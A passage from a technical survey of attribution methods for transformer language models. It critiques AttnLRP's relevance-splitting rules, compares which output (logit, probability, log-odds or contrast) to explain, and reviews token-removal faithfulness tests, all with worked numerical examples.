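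This problem gets worse with depth. If a word's information passes through the values of three attention layers, AttnLRP multiplies that route's contribution by one eighth, but it doesn't reduce the contribution of information that stays on the residual path. Some relevance returns through queries and keys, but it may go to different tokens. The equal split can therefore change the ranking of the tokens as well as the size of their scores.

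### One function, three sets of scores

You and colleagues object that the equal split depends on the order in which a program multiplies. Their example is $x_1x_2x_3$ at (2, 3, 4), which equals 24. If the program computes $(x_1x_2)x_3$, the last multiplication gives 12 to $x_3$ and 12 to the product $x_1x_2$, which then splits into 6 and 6. If it computes $x_1(x_2x_3)$, the 12 goes to $x_1$ instead. And if it multiplies all three at once, AttnLRP's own rule for $N$ factors gives each input 8:

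| Method | $x_1 = 2$ | $x_2 = 3$ | $x_3 = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split, $(x_1x_2)x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Equal split, $x_1(x_2x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Equal split, all three at once | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| GI and leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 |

All three splits conserve the output. The grouping gives no information about how the inputs influence the output, so this violates implementation invariance, and a difference in reasoning can't justify it.

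You et al. then tested the effect in a small network with linear attention, which leaves out the softmax. The network can compute its output as $(QK^\top)V$ or as $Q(K^\top V)$, which are equal. They trained on MNIST digits shrunk to 14 × 14 pixels, reached about 85% accuracy, and gave both versions the same weights. The AttnLRP scores of the two versions correlated at 0.79, while leave-one-out and integrated gradients each gave the same scores for both.

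The halving accounts for the difference. In the first version, AttnLRP multiplies the contribution through the values by ½ and those through the queries and keys by ¼. In the second, it multiplies the contribution through the queries by ½ instead. The scores still partly agree because the queries, keys and values all come from the same image.

The experiment doesn't show that invariance makes scores faithful. Integrated gradients had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out, which is worse agreement than AttnLRP's 0.07 and −0.07. All three results are poor, and the network tested is very different from a language model.

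### Does the objection apply to ordinary attention?

Standard attention applies softmax between the two products, which prevents regrouping them. You et al. acknowledge this and say only that standard attention may have a similar problem. The softmax reply is sound as far as it goes. Regrouping the fixed weight matrices around attention doesn't cause trouble either, because they receive no relevance and the ε-rule doesn't halve anything there.

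But transformers contain other products, such as $\text{SiLU}(g)\cdot u$ in Llama's feed-forward blocks, where $g$ and $u$ both come from the same token's vector. SiLU is itself a product, $g\cdot\sigma(g)$, where $\sigma$ rises from 0 to 1. Programs usually compute $\text{SiLU}(g)$ first and then multiply by $u$, so $g$ and $u$ each get half of the relevance. If a program computed $g\cdot(\sigma(g)\cdot u)$ instead, the same rules would give $g$ three quarters and $u$ one quarter. The total relevance of that token's vector at this layer would stay the same, but it would be divided differently among the vector's dimensions, which could change the token scores once relevance is propagated back through earlier layers.

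Programmers nearly always apply SiLU first, so two people who run AttnLRP on the same Llama model should get the same scores. The problem is more serious for software that follows a program's recorded operations, such as Lee and Millan Arias's DynamicLRP, because programs can record the same function in different ways. It also applies directly to models with linear attention. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) includes one such model, the vision model EfficientViT, in its comparison of attribution methods.

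### Two arguments against the softmax rule

You et al. also argue that propagating relevance through softmax is misleading even when the grouping is fixed. Their first reason is what they call structural bias. When all the matching scores are equal, softmax still produces nonzero weights, which reflect its default behavior rather than evidence in the input. They say LRP then spreads relevance evenly across the inputs, although removing any one of them might have almost no effect.

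This description fits the older rule, which divides the bias's share equally, better than it fits AttnLRP. AttnLRP's formula multiplies by the matching scores, so they receive no relevance if they are all zero. If they are all 5, the relevance they receive adds up to zero. The default behavior still affects the result, because the attention weights receive half of the relevance, which softmax then absorbs.

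Their second reason, linearization error, is stronger. The rule uses softmax's slope at the actual matching scores, but removing a token can change those scores a lot. Suppose two tokens both have matching scores of 5, with values of 1 and 0. The attention weights are equal, so the output is 0.5. AttnLRP gives the matching scores relevances of 0.625 and −0.625. Setting the first score to zero lowers the output by 0.493, and setting the second to zero raises it by the same amount, so the estimates are somewhat too large. With matching scores of 50, the relevances grow to 6.25 and −6.25, while the true effects stay below 0.5 in magnitude.

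The error therefore exaggerates the effect when large scores are close together and understates it when one token already has nearly all the attention, as in the "Bob" example. No single correction factor would fix both cases.

You et al. found that CP-LRP agreed better with leave-one-out on BERT, which fits this argument. But CP-LRP also gives the values all of the relevance instead of half. As You et al. note, the comparison combines the two changes, so it can't isolate the effect of the softmax rule.

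### Later versions choose the shares differently

Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, keep AttnLRP's treatment of softmax but replace the equal split with adjustable shares for the query, key and value routes:

$$\mu_Q + \mu_K + \mu_V = 1$$

Each method multiplies the full contributions through the query, key and value routes by a share for each route. The shares are ¼, ¼ and ½ in AttnLRP and 0, 0 and 1 in CP-LRP. Gradient-times-input (GI) uses 1 for all three, so its scores add up to too much. Gated feed-forward blocks have a similar pair of shares.

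Setting the shares directly makes the convention explicit and removes the dependence on grouping in linear attention, because $\mu_V$ no longer depends on which product the program computes first. But someone still has to choose the shares, and no property of the model determines them. Jantsch and colleagues describe the softmax approximation as stable but non-conservative, and they give up conservation to get a more robust gradient.

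HiLRP builds on AttnLRP's rules for the inside of a transformer block, but Nishankar and colleagues say they use CP-LRP as the attention rule for every family of vision transformer. This choice prioritizes accounting for the output but leaves out how the model computed its attention weights.

### Relevance for positions

A token's position can matter as well as its identity. Bakish and colleagues argue that earlier versions of LRP don't account for position, and they propose treating each input as a word vector $E_t$ paired with a separate set of positional inputs, one for each layer that uses position. These positional inputs receive relevance that would otherwise go elsewhere or disappear.

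For models that add a position vector $P_t$ to the word vector, such as BERT and GPT-2, the ε-rule for addition divides the relevance of the sum, dimension by dimension:

$$R(P_t) = P_t\,\frac{R(E_t + P_t)}{E_t + P_t + \varepsilon}$$

Suppose the word vector is (2, 0, 1), the position vector is (1, 2, 0), and their sum has relevances of 0.6, −0.4 and 0.2. The word gets 0.4, 0 and 0.2, and the position gets 0.2, −0.4 and 0. Their totals are 0.6 and −0.2, which add up to 0.4, the total relevance of the summed vector. Scoring only the word vector breaks conservation, as Bakish and colleagues prove. Scoring the summed embedding already includes the position, so separating the two changes the result only if their relevances are then added up differently.

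AttnLRP treats the rotation of queries and keys in models such as Llama as a constant. Bakish and colleagues treat the rotation matrix $M_t$ as an input and apply the equal split to its product with the query and with the key:

$$R(M_t) = \tfrac{1}{2}R(\tilde{q}_t) + \tfrac{1}{2}R(\tilde{k}_t)$$

where $\tilde{q}_t$ and $\tilde{k}_t$ are the rotated vectors. They repeat this in every layer.

For this to conserve relevance, the unrotated queries and keys must receive only the other half. Bakish and colleagues also say that the word part follows AttnLRP's rules, which let queries and keys keep all of the relevance. Following both instructions literally would count half of the relevance twice. Their proof of conservation also assumes that the underlying method loses no relevance, which isn't true of AttnLRP's softmax rule.

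A third scheme, ALiBi, lowers each matching score by a penalty proportional to the distance between the two tokens. Bakish and colleagues divide the penalty's relevance between the two position numbers. For tokens at positions 10 and 9, their formula assigns shares of 10 and 9 times that relevance (the second should be negative for the shares to sum to the original amount). At positions 1,000 and 999, the shares are 1,000 and 999 times the relevance. ALiBi uses only the distance, which is 1 in both cases, so adding text before a sentence could greatly change the attribution scores without changing how the model relates the two tokens.

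### Is the result still a score for the token?

The last step in Bakish and colleagues' method sums only the positive entries, across the dimensions of the word vector and all the positional inputs. They do this to keep negative contributions in the final layers from cancelling positional relevance found elsewhere.

In the example with the sum of 0.4, the positive entries add up to 0.8. If the explained output switches from "positive minus negative" to "negative minus positive", every relevance changes sign. The plain sum then goes from 0.4 to −0.4, but the sum of positive entries goes from 0.8 to 0.4, so the same token appears to support both answers. Because this score is never negative, it can't show that a word like "not" lowers an output. It also depends on how finely the method divides the input, since splitting a zero into 5 and −5 adds 5 to the score. Sums of positive entries aren't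 shares of the output, though they may still rank tokens usefully.

The positional part may also reflect more than position. The rule for rotations assigns it half of the relevance that the rotated query and key received, even if the key matched because of the word's meaning. The rule assigns the same fraction at position 0, where the rotation leaves the vector unchanged. This may help explain why scores from positions alone did almost as well as AttnLRP in Bakish and colleagues' removal tests, because those scores contain information about which words the model attended to.

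Bakish and colleagues report that positions received 17%, 22% and 9% of all relevance in three sizes of DeiT, a vision transformer. The propagation rules partly determine how relevance is divided in advance, so such percentages do not directly measure how much the model relied on position.

The main theoretical example from Bakish and colleagues is a tiny ALiBi model whose query, key and value matrices are all zero, so its output depends on position and a constant, not on the words. AttnLRP gives every token a score of zero. They call this unfaithful because it hides the role of position. But zero is correct if a token's score is meant to measure how much the word affected the output, since replacing any word with another would not change the output.

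Whether a token's score should include its position depends on the comparison the user wants to make. Swapping "Ann" for "Bob" leaves the position unchanged, so the user needs only the word's part of the score. Deleting a token removes both the word and its position, and can shift the tokens after it, so a combined score is easier to defend. For deletion, a signed sum of the two parts would keep the meaning of a token score, while the positive-only total measures something else.

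## How the choice of explained output changes the scores

Gradient times input (GI) and both versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) can explain a logit, a probability, a log-probability or the difference between two logits. Choosing a different output can change how the tokens rank by attribution score, even if the method, model and sentence stay the same.

### Four outputs and their gradients

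Let $z_k$ be the logit of answer $k$ and $p_k$ its probability. If $c$ is the answer to explain and $r$ is a rival answer, the gradients are:

| Explained output | Formula | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | $z_c$ | $\nabla z_c$ |
| Log-probability | $\log p_c$ | $\nabla z_c - \sum_k p_k \nabla z_k$ |
| Probability | $p_c$ | $p_c\left(\nabla z_c - \sum_k p_k \nabla z_k\right)$ |
| Contrastive target | $z_c - z_r$ | $\nabla z_c - \nabla z_r$ |

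The log-probability is the logit minus $\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$. The gradient of the subtracted term is the average of all the logits' gradients, weighted by the answers' probabilities. The gradient of the probability is the gradient of the log-probability multiplied by $p_c$. *ECSEL* (2026) derives this expression for a new type of classifier, using proportional changes in each feature, which amounts to GI. It notes that a feature raises a class's probability only if its effect on that class exceeds its weighted average effect on all classes.

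Since the probabilities add up to 1, the log-probability's gradient can also be written as

$$\nabla \log p_c = \sum_{k \neq c} p_k\,(\nabla z_c - \nabla z_k)$$

A token's GI score for the log-probability is the sum of its contrastive scores against every other answer, each weighted by that other answer's probability. If the model gives "pie" a probability of 0.999, the weights add up to only 0.001, so every token's score for the log-probability of "pie" is close to zero. Scores for the probability itself also shrink to nearly zero.

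Dividing the log-probability's gradient by $1 - p_c$ solves this problem. This gives the gradient of the log-odds, $\log\frac{p_c}{1-p_c}$, in which the rivals' weights always add up to 1. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) compares the two outputs for a related task, tracing a model's answers to its training documents. It shows that the log-probability's gradient approaches zero as the model becomes confident, while the gradient of the log-odds with respect to the logits stays away from zero. The layers below the logits could still shrink either gradient.

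### A token that raises both logits

Suppose a classifier has two classes and no biases. Token A adds 2 to both logits, while token B adds 1 to the first and −1 to the second. The logits are then 3 and 1, and the first class has a probability of 0.881.

| Explained output | Value | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First logit | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| First logit minus second | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Log-probability of the first class | −0.127 | 0 | 0.24 |
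| Probability of the first class | 0.881 | 0 | 0.21 |

A gets the highest score when the first logit is explained, but removing A leaves the probability at 0.881, while removing B lowers it to 0.5. A's score of 2 correctly matches the drop in the logit when A is removed, but that drop has no effect on the prediction.

The scores for the logit add up to the logit, and those for the contrast add up to the contrast. The scores for the probability add up to 0.21 instead of the actual probability, 0.881, because softmax isn't linear. *IG-Lens* (2026) shows that integrated gradients can divide a change in probability exactly if the path includes the softmax, although *IG-Lens* divides the change among layers instead of tokens.

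In GPT-2, the part of the logit that doesn't affect the prediction can be very large. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) reports that the target's raw logit is around −100, so LRP scores that add up to it mostly explain an arbitrary offset. The paper subtracts the logit of a rival answer when the task supplies one, and the average logit of the whole vocabulary otherwise. Subtracting the average removes the offset and doesn't cause scores to vanish when the model is confident. But it gives every vocabulary entry the same weight, so thousands of implausible continuations together count for far more than the few plausible ones.

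### When more answers change the ranking

With two classes, the probability depends only on the difference between the logits, and

$$\nabla p_1 = p_1 p_2\,\nabla(z_1 - z_2)$$

GI on the probability therefore multiplies every token's contrastive score by the same positive number, 0.105 in the example above, so the ranking does not change. This also holds for CP-LRP and AttnLRP if the output softmax keeps its ordinary gradient, because both are GI on a modified backward pass.

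The multiplier does matter when comparing scores from different texts. It is 0.25 for a review whose positive and negative logits are equal and about 0.00005 when they are 10 apart, so averages over many reviews would mostly reflect the ambiguous ones. When Ali and colleagues compared the scores of names across film reviews, they explained the difference between the positive and negative outputs, which avoids this problem if those outputs are logits.

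With three or more answers, the ranking can change too. Suppose "pie", "tart" and "juice" have logits of 2, 0 and 1, which give probabilities of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. Token C adds 1 to "pie" and "juice" and subtracts 1 from "tart". Token D adds 1 to "pie" and "tart" and subtracts 1 from "juice". A bias adds 1 to "juice".

| Explained output | Score of C | Score of D |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of "pie" | 1 | 1 |
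| "Pie" minus "tart" | 2 | 0 |
| "Pie" minus "juice" | 0 | 2 |
| Log-probability of "pie" | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| Probability of "pie" | 0.12 | 0.33 |

The contrast with "tart" ranks C first, while the probability of "pie" ranks D first, because D lowers the score of the other, stronger rival. The probability's ranking matches the effect of removal, since removing D lowers the probability of "pie" by 0.41, compared with 0.24 for C. The contrast's ranking is correct for the narrower question of why the model preferred "pie" to "tart", for which D can be ignored.

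The log-probability and the probability give the same GI ranking for any number of answers, because their gradients differ only by the factor $p_c$.

### Raising the temperature

LRP has the same problem as GI if it starts from the probability. Under AttnLRP's softmax rule, when the probability is 1, all the relevance goes to the softmax's bias and none reaches the logits. In its appendix, *AttnLRP* suggests raising the temperature $T$, which divides the logits before the softmax, to make the probabilities less extreme. *AttnLRP* doesn't test this, because all of its LRP experiments remove the output softmax and start from logits.

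With two classes and logits 10 apart, raising the temperature $T$ from 1 to 5 makes the scores more than 400 times as large, without changing the ranking. With more classes, raising $T$ also changes the rivals' relative weights. In the example with "pie", the score of D is 2.7 times that of C at $T = 1$ and 1.6 times at $T = 2$. At very high temperatures all rivals have nearly equal weight, as they do when the average logit is subtracted. The user also has to choose $T$, and the scores explain probabilities that the model didn't produce. The log-odds seem a better choice, since they prevent the scores from vanishing and keep the rivals' relative weights.

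Jantsch and colleagues give another reason to start from logits. Relevance cannot bypass the output softmax, so a poor approximation there affects every score in the network. A poor approximation of the softmax inside attention does less damage because relevance can bypass it through the value vectors.

### What researchers explain in practice

Logits are the usual choice. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) calls their gradients the more common option but uses log-probabilities to match its theory of training. *AttnLRP* omits the output softmax for every method it compares except AtMan, which suppresses attention to a token and relies on the softmax to measure the effect. AtMan's results in that comparison therefore reflect both a different method and a different explained output. In a benchmark based on grammatical agreement, Arras and colleagues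 explain the logit of one verb form minus the logit of another.

*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) lists the choice of explained quantity, such as a logit or a probability, among five choices that determine what an attribution means. Nguyen tested integrated gradients on 120 questions put to OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model, and found that changing such choices one at a time substantially changed the rankings. Some of the change may be numerical error, because the scores often don't sum to the change in output as they should on this model, whose choice of experts can change along the integration path.

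Results for integrated gradients don't carry over directly to GI. For example, GI always ranks tokens the same way for the log-probability and the probability, but integrated gradients can rank them differently because it adds up gradients at many points, and $p_c$ varies between those points.

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) gives some evidence against using logits. It uses another variant of integrated gradients, and switching from probabilities to logits worsened its test score in all nine combinations of dataset and classifier, though the ranking of the compared methods stayed the same. This is also weak evidence about GI. The path from an uninformative baseline passes through points where the prediction is still uncertain and the probability's gradient is large, while GI uses only the gradient at the actual input, where the prediction may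 already be certain and that gradient small.

### Why "barking" and not "crying"?

A language model chooses each token from tens of thousands, and an input word can support that choice in several ways at once. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) gives the example "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Ordinary gradient-times-input usually gives the highest score to the word just before the prediction. Here that word is "from", which must be followed by a verb ending in "-ing", so its high score doesn't explain why the model chose "barking" over other such verbs. Contrastive scores, which explain the choice of one token over another, highlight "dog" when the alternative is "crying" and "stop" when it is "walking".

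The contrastive version of GI is

$$R_t = e_t \cdot \nabla_{e_t}\big(q(\text{target}) - q(\text{rival})\big)$$

where $q$ is the model's output for a token. Yin and Neubig describe this output as a logit in one place and as a probability in another, and the two are not equivalent. For "pie" and "tart" in the example above, the difference in probabilities gives C and D scores of about 0.28 each, while the difference in logits gives 2 and 0. A difference in log-probabilities is safe, because it always equals the difference in logits.

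To test the method, Yin and Neubig used pairs of sentences from BLiMP, a collection in which a small change makes a sentence ungrammatical, as in "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and "Many teenagers were helping herself". They wrote rules to mark the word that should settle the choice, here "teenagers", and checked how high each method ranked it. The table shows the average of 1 divided by the marked word's rank, so 1 would be perfect:

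| Scores | GPT-2 | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| GI | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Contrastive GI | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Zeroing each token in turn | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Zeroing each token, contrastive | 0.65 | 0.71 |

The contrast improved both methods on both models. But on GPT-Neo it only raised GI to the level of random scores, while zeroing each token worked much better. This is consistent with GI's faults inside a transformer, which a better choice of output to explain can't fix. Contrastive GI also did worse than ordinary GI on GPT-2 when measured by the total score on the marked words (0.15 compared with 0.25). The gains in rank on GPT-2 were larger for sentence types where the marked word was farther from the prediction, as one would expect if ordinary GI favors the word just before the prediction.

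The test also assumes that the models use the grammatically relevant word. If a model picks "themselves" for some other reason, a faithful explanation would score poorly.

Yin and Neubig then asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 would prefer. The students were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with GI and 65.6% with contrastive GI. The gain from the contrast is statistically significant but small, and it shows only that the scores helped people predict the model's choices.

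Contrastive explanations for language began with classifiers. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) identifies the label a feature supports and the alternative label it counts against. The alternative is easy to choose when there are few labels, but a language model has thousands of possible alternatives, and each can give different scores. Yin and Neubig grouped alternatives by the scores they produced and found that the groups often made linguistic sense. For the target "he", for example, one group contained "she", "her", "herself" and other female pronouns.

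A word can affect the model's prediction and still get a contrastive score of zero. In "My grandma makes the best apple", the word "apple" may raise "pie" and "tart" equally and rule out "soup". The contrast between "pie" and "tart" then gives "apple" a score of zero, although without it the model might have predicted neither. Explaining the log-odds instead would give "apple" credit for favoring "pie" over "soup", in proportion to how likely "soup" is. But if the context has already made "soup" very unlikely, that credit is small too.

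### What the output head adds

The head, the part of the model that turns the last layer's vectors into logits, can also distort the scores. BERT's usual classification head first passes the classification token's final vector through a pooling layer, which multiplies it by a matrix and applies tanh, a function that levels off at −1 and 1. For a tanh input of 1, GI passes on 55% of the relevance, but for an input of 3 it passes on only 3%. Information that the model encodes in the most strongly activated units can therefore almost disappear from the scores. A contrast doesn't help, because both logits depend on the same pooled vector. LRP's identity rule helps, but only if the software also applies it to the head.

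GPT-2 and Llama have no such pooling layer, but they normalize the final vector just before computing the logits, and no residual connection bypasses this normalization. Ali and colleagues' result on normalization implies that the GI scores of the numbers in that vector add up to almost zero, whichever output is explained. If the part of the vector that came from "grandma" gets a score of 0.6, the rest must get about −0.6 in total. CP-LRP and AttnLRP avoid this by holding the normalization factor constant.

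Biases in the head add to the logits but don't come from any token. In the example with three answers, the logit of "pie" minus that of "juice" is 1, but the scores of C and D add up to 2. The missing −1 comes from the bias, which favors "juice" over "pie" by 1. A contrast cancels only the part of the bias that both answers share, so common words can keep an advantage over rare ones, and the token scores don't include this advantage.

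### Answers of several tokens

If the answer is "grandma" and the tokenizer splits it into "grand" and "ma", there are two predictions to explain. The simplest option is to explain only the first. *AttnLRP* does this for Flan-T5, which usually starts with the answer. For Mixtral, which answers in full sentences, *AttnLRP* finds the answer's tokens in the sentence, computes scores for each and adds them up.

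Adding up scores that start from logits amounts to explaining the sum of the logits, including an arbitrary offset at each position. The log-probabilities have a clearer meaning, because they add up to the log-probability of the whole answer:

$$\log p(y_1, \dots, y_n \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

They also weight the tokens differently. If "ma" has a probability of 0.99 after "grand", the weights of the alternative tokens add up to 0.01, so "ma" contributes little to the total. This suits a user who wants to know why the model produced "grandma", since "grand" nearly determined "ma". But if the model gave both tokens a probability near 1, all the scores become tiny. To compare two long answers, one can explain the difference between their log-probabilities, but this takes a separate pass for each answer once their wording diverges.

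The tokens the model has already written are also part of its input, so they receive scores too. In Nguyen's example, a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". Much of the attribution for "noir" falls on "Le chien est", which helps predict what kind of word comes next. Nguyen calls it the self-attribution fallacy when a user concludes from this that the English sentence mattered little. In the experiment with OLMoE, the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the attribution, and the question received 25%.

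Nguyen's remedy is to hold the generated tokens fixed and score only the prompt, which moves the emphasis to "black". With integrated gradients, this changes the prompt tokens' scores because the path is different. With GI, those scores stay the same because each gradient already treats all the other tokens as fixed, so leaving out the generated tokens only removes them from the heat map. Neither version captures how the prompt led the model to write "Le chien est". To include that, the explained output has to cover the whole answer.

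### Reading a logit at every token

Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar (2025), in *NormXLogit*, use the head in a different way, without a backward pass. They apply it to the final vector of every token, as if each were the vector from which the model makes its prediction, and record the logit of the predicted class. They then multiply this logit by the length of the token's input embedding:

$$R_t = \lVert e_t \rVert \cdot z_c(h_t)$$

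where $h_t$ is the token's final vector and $z_c(h_t)$ is the logit that the head computes from it. The method rests on two assumptions. The first is that final vectors still mostly represent their own words, because of the residual connections. The second is that the classification token's vector comes to resemble those of the words that matter most. The embedding's length is included because rarer, more informative words tend to have longer embeddings.

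The method did well when Abbasi and colleagues removed the highest-scoring tokens. On film reviews, removing them lowered Llama 2's probability for its predicted class by an average of 0.34, compared with 0.24 for GI and 0.26 for a random ranking. The comparison used unsigned GI scores, so the result doesn't apply to signed GI. When they kept only the highest-scoring tokens, the method often did worse than GI. For BERT on MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the method did slightly worse than a random ranking.

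The architecture gives a strong reason to doubt the second assumption. In the last layer, the classification token gathers information from the other tokens' vectors as they were before that layer, and the model doesn't use their final vectors. Replacing the final vector of "dull" with a different one would change the token's score but not the prediction. A high score can therefore at most correlate with a token's influence. Llama 2 makes its prediction from the vector at the last position, so the last token's score contains the model's entire logit, even if that token is a full stop.

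Multiplying each token's logit by the length of its embedding can also change the ranking of tokens when the model's probabilities stay the same. Suppose two tokens have logits of 2 and 1 and embeddings of length 1 and 1.5, so their scores are 2 and 1.5. If the head had a bias that added 5 to the logit of every class, the probabilities would not change, but the scores would become 7 and 9, reversing the ranking. Using the difference between two logits would fix this, but it wouldn't make the prediction depend on the final vectors.

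On BLiMP sentences that test singular and plural agreement, Abbasi and colleagues also recorded the logit of the word "plural" at each token, although "plural" was not one of the possible answers. These logits identified the grammatically decisive words better than the correct answer's logits did. This suggests that the method detects what information is present at each token, which may not be what the model used to make its prediction.

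## How token-removal tests work and what can mislead them

Removal tests are the most common way to check token scores. Abbasi and colleagues ran them on NormXLogit by removing its highest-scoring tokens or keeping only those tokens. If a method has found the tokens that the model used, removing them should change the output quickly. Papers run these tests differently, and the details can decide which method performs best.

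### From a ranking to a curve

The procedure comes from image classification, where researchers call it pixel-flipping. As defined in *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025), the test sorts the parts of the input by score, replaces them one after another with a placeholder, starting with the most relevant, and records the output after each step. A smaller area under the curve of these outputs indicates a better explanation. For text, the parts are tokens, and the placeholder might be a mask token or a zero vector.

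If $x^{(k)}$ is the input without the first $k$ of its $N$ tokens, the area is simply the average output:

$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f(x^{(k)})$$

Removing the most relevant tokens first should make the output fall fast and give a small area, $A_{\text{most}}$. Removing the least relevant first should barely change the output until late and give a large area, $A_{\text{least}}$. Many papers report the gap, $A_{\text{least}} - A_{\text{most}}$. A random ranking has an expected gap of zero, which provides a fixed baseline that neither area has on its own.

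Take the review "Slow but funny and moving", with one token per word. Suppose the explained output is the logit of "positive" minus the logit of "negative", and each word adds a fixed amount to it: −3 for "slow", 1 for "but", 4 for "funny", 0 for "and" and 2 for "moving". The output is 4. Method A gives exactly these contributions as scores. Method B gives only their sizes, so "slow" gets 3. A's order is then funny, moving, but, and, slow, while B's is funny, slow, moving, but, and:

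| Tokens removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output, A's order | 4 | 0 | −2 | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| Output, B's order | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A's curve falls below zero because removing the praise first leaves "slow" in the review. B's curve goes back up at the second step because removing "slow" makes the review more positive. The areas under the curves are −1.6 for A and 0.8 for B, so A does better on this test.

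### The measures in use

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, work with the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which is the average drop in the output:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big(f(x) - f(x^{(k)})\big)$$

Comprehensiveness is the AOPC with the most relevant tokens removed first, and higher is better. Sufficiency is the AOPC with the least relevant tokens removed first, and lower is better because the remaining tokens should be enough to preserve the output. Some papers use only a few points on the curve. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) removes the top 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens for comprehensiveness, and keeps only those tokens for sufficiency.

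Ali and colleagues use two other measures. For the area under the activation curve (AUAC), they start from a sentence made entirely of "unknown" tokens, restore the original tokens with the highest scores first, and average the probability of the correct class. Restoring tokens in this order retraces the least-relevant-first curve from its other end. For AU-MSE, they remove the tokens with the smallest absolute scores first and average the squared change in the logits:

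$$\text{AU-MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big(f(x) - f(x^{(k)})\big)^2$$

Other tests remove one thing at a time. The simplest is the correlation between the token scores and the leave-one-out (LOO) scores. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, object that cumulative removal mixes up the effects of different parts, since the lowest-ranked part goes only after everything else has gone. They remove groups of pixels separately and compare every pair:

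$$F = \frac{\sum_{i<j} s_{ij}\,(R_i - R_j)}{\sum_{i<j} |R_i - R_j|}$$

Here the groups are ordered from highest to lowest score, and $s_{ij}$ is 1 if removing group $i$ has at least as large an effect as removing group $j$, and −1 otherwise. Mistakes about pairs with very different scores therefore count more.

With each word as its own group, the review gives these results:

| Measure | Better if | Method A | Method B |
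|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the two areas | higher | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| Comprehensiveness | higher | 5.6 | 3.2 |
| Sufficiency | lower | −0.8 | 1.6 |
| AUAC | higher | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Correlation with LOO | higher | 1 | 0.24 |
| Pairwise coefficient $F$ | higher | 1 | 0.40 |
| AU-MSE, removing in each method's own order | lower | 7.6 | 5.2 |

The names of these tests are not consistent across papers. Wu and colleagues, for example, use "comprehensiveness" for removing the least relevant pixels, so lower scores are better in their tables.

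### Signed or absolute scores

When tokens are ranked by signed score, method B does better than method A on AU-MSE, although B's score for "slow" is wrong. AU-MSE penalizes any change in the output, in either direction. A's order removes "slow" first, which raises the output from 4 to 7, while B's order starts with "and" and "but", which hardly matter. Ali and colleagues rank by absolute score, which gives A and B the same order and the same result. Someone who forgot to take absolute values would conclude that B was better.

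The choice also matters on real models. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, ranked tokens both ways for RoBERTa, a model with nearly the same architecture as BERT, on SST-2 film reviews. They masked the top-ranked tokens and measured the area between the model's performance curve and the curve for random masking. Higher is better, and a negative number is worse than random:

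| Scores | Ranked by signed score | Ranked by absolute score |
|---|---|---|
| GI | −3.7 | 7.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.8 | 13.7 |
| LOO | 51.6 | 16.6 |

The signed versions of integrated gradients and LOO do much better than the unsigned ones because they can remove the evidence for one class and leave the evidence for the other, as A's order does. The model then predicts the wrong class, which hurts its performance more than an empty input would. Signed GI does worse than unsigned GI, so its signs were evidently misleading here. One possible reason is that Madsen, Reddy and Chandar apply GI to the word embedding alone, although RoBERTa, like BERT, normalizes the embeddings before the first layer.

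Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, argue that common tests don't check the signs of scores. Some correlate the size of each score with the size of the token's effect, which would give method B a correlation of 1. Their test removes the token with the largest absolute score and counts a violation if the output moves opposite to the direction the score's sign implies. In the example, both methods give "funny" the largest absolute score, so B would pass.

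Removal tests with signed rankings penalize B, but only because its sign error changes the order. Adding 5 to all of A's scores would give "slow" a score of 2, making it appear to support the positive class, but every curve would stay the same.

### Text the model has never seen

A review with half its words masked looks very different from the text most classifiers were trained on. Hooker and colleagues pointed out that a drop in performance could then come from the missing information or from the unfamiliar input. Hase and colleagues think this isn't quite the right objection, because for one trained model, replacing the tokens clearly caused the output to change. They think the problem is what determines the size of that change.

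In their example, BERT learns to classify the sentiment of single words. Masking the word leaves only a mask token, an input that never occurred in training. The model's output for this input depends largely on the initial random weights and the training settings. That output affects every removal score, though readers expect the scores to reflect what the model learned from data.

One fix is to retrain the model on masked text. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted a method called "remove and retrain" from image classification. They mask the highest-scoring 10% of tokens throughout the dataset, train a new model on what is left, and repeat this for 20%, 30% and so on. If the new models do worse than models trained with random tokens masked, the high-scoring tokens were more important than random ones. But this takes many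 rounds of training, and it tests the retrained models rather than the one the scores explain. The masks can also leak the correct label, since their positions depend on scores computed for it.

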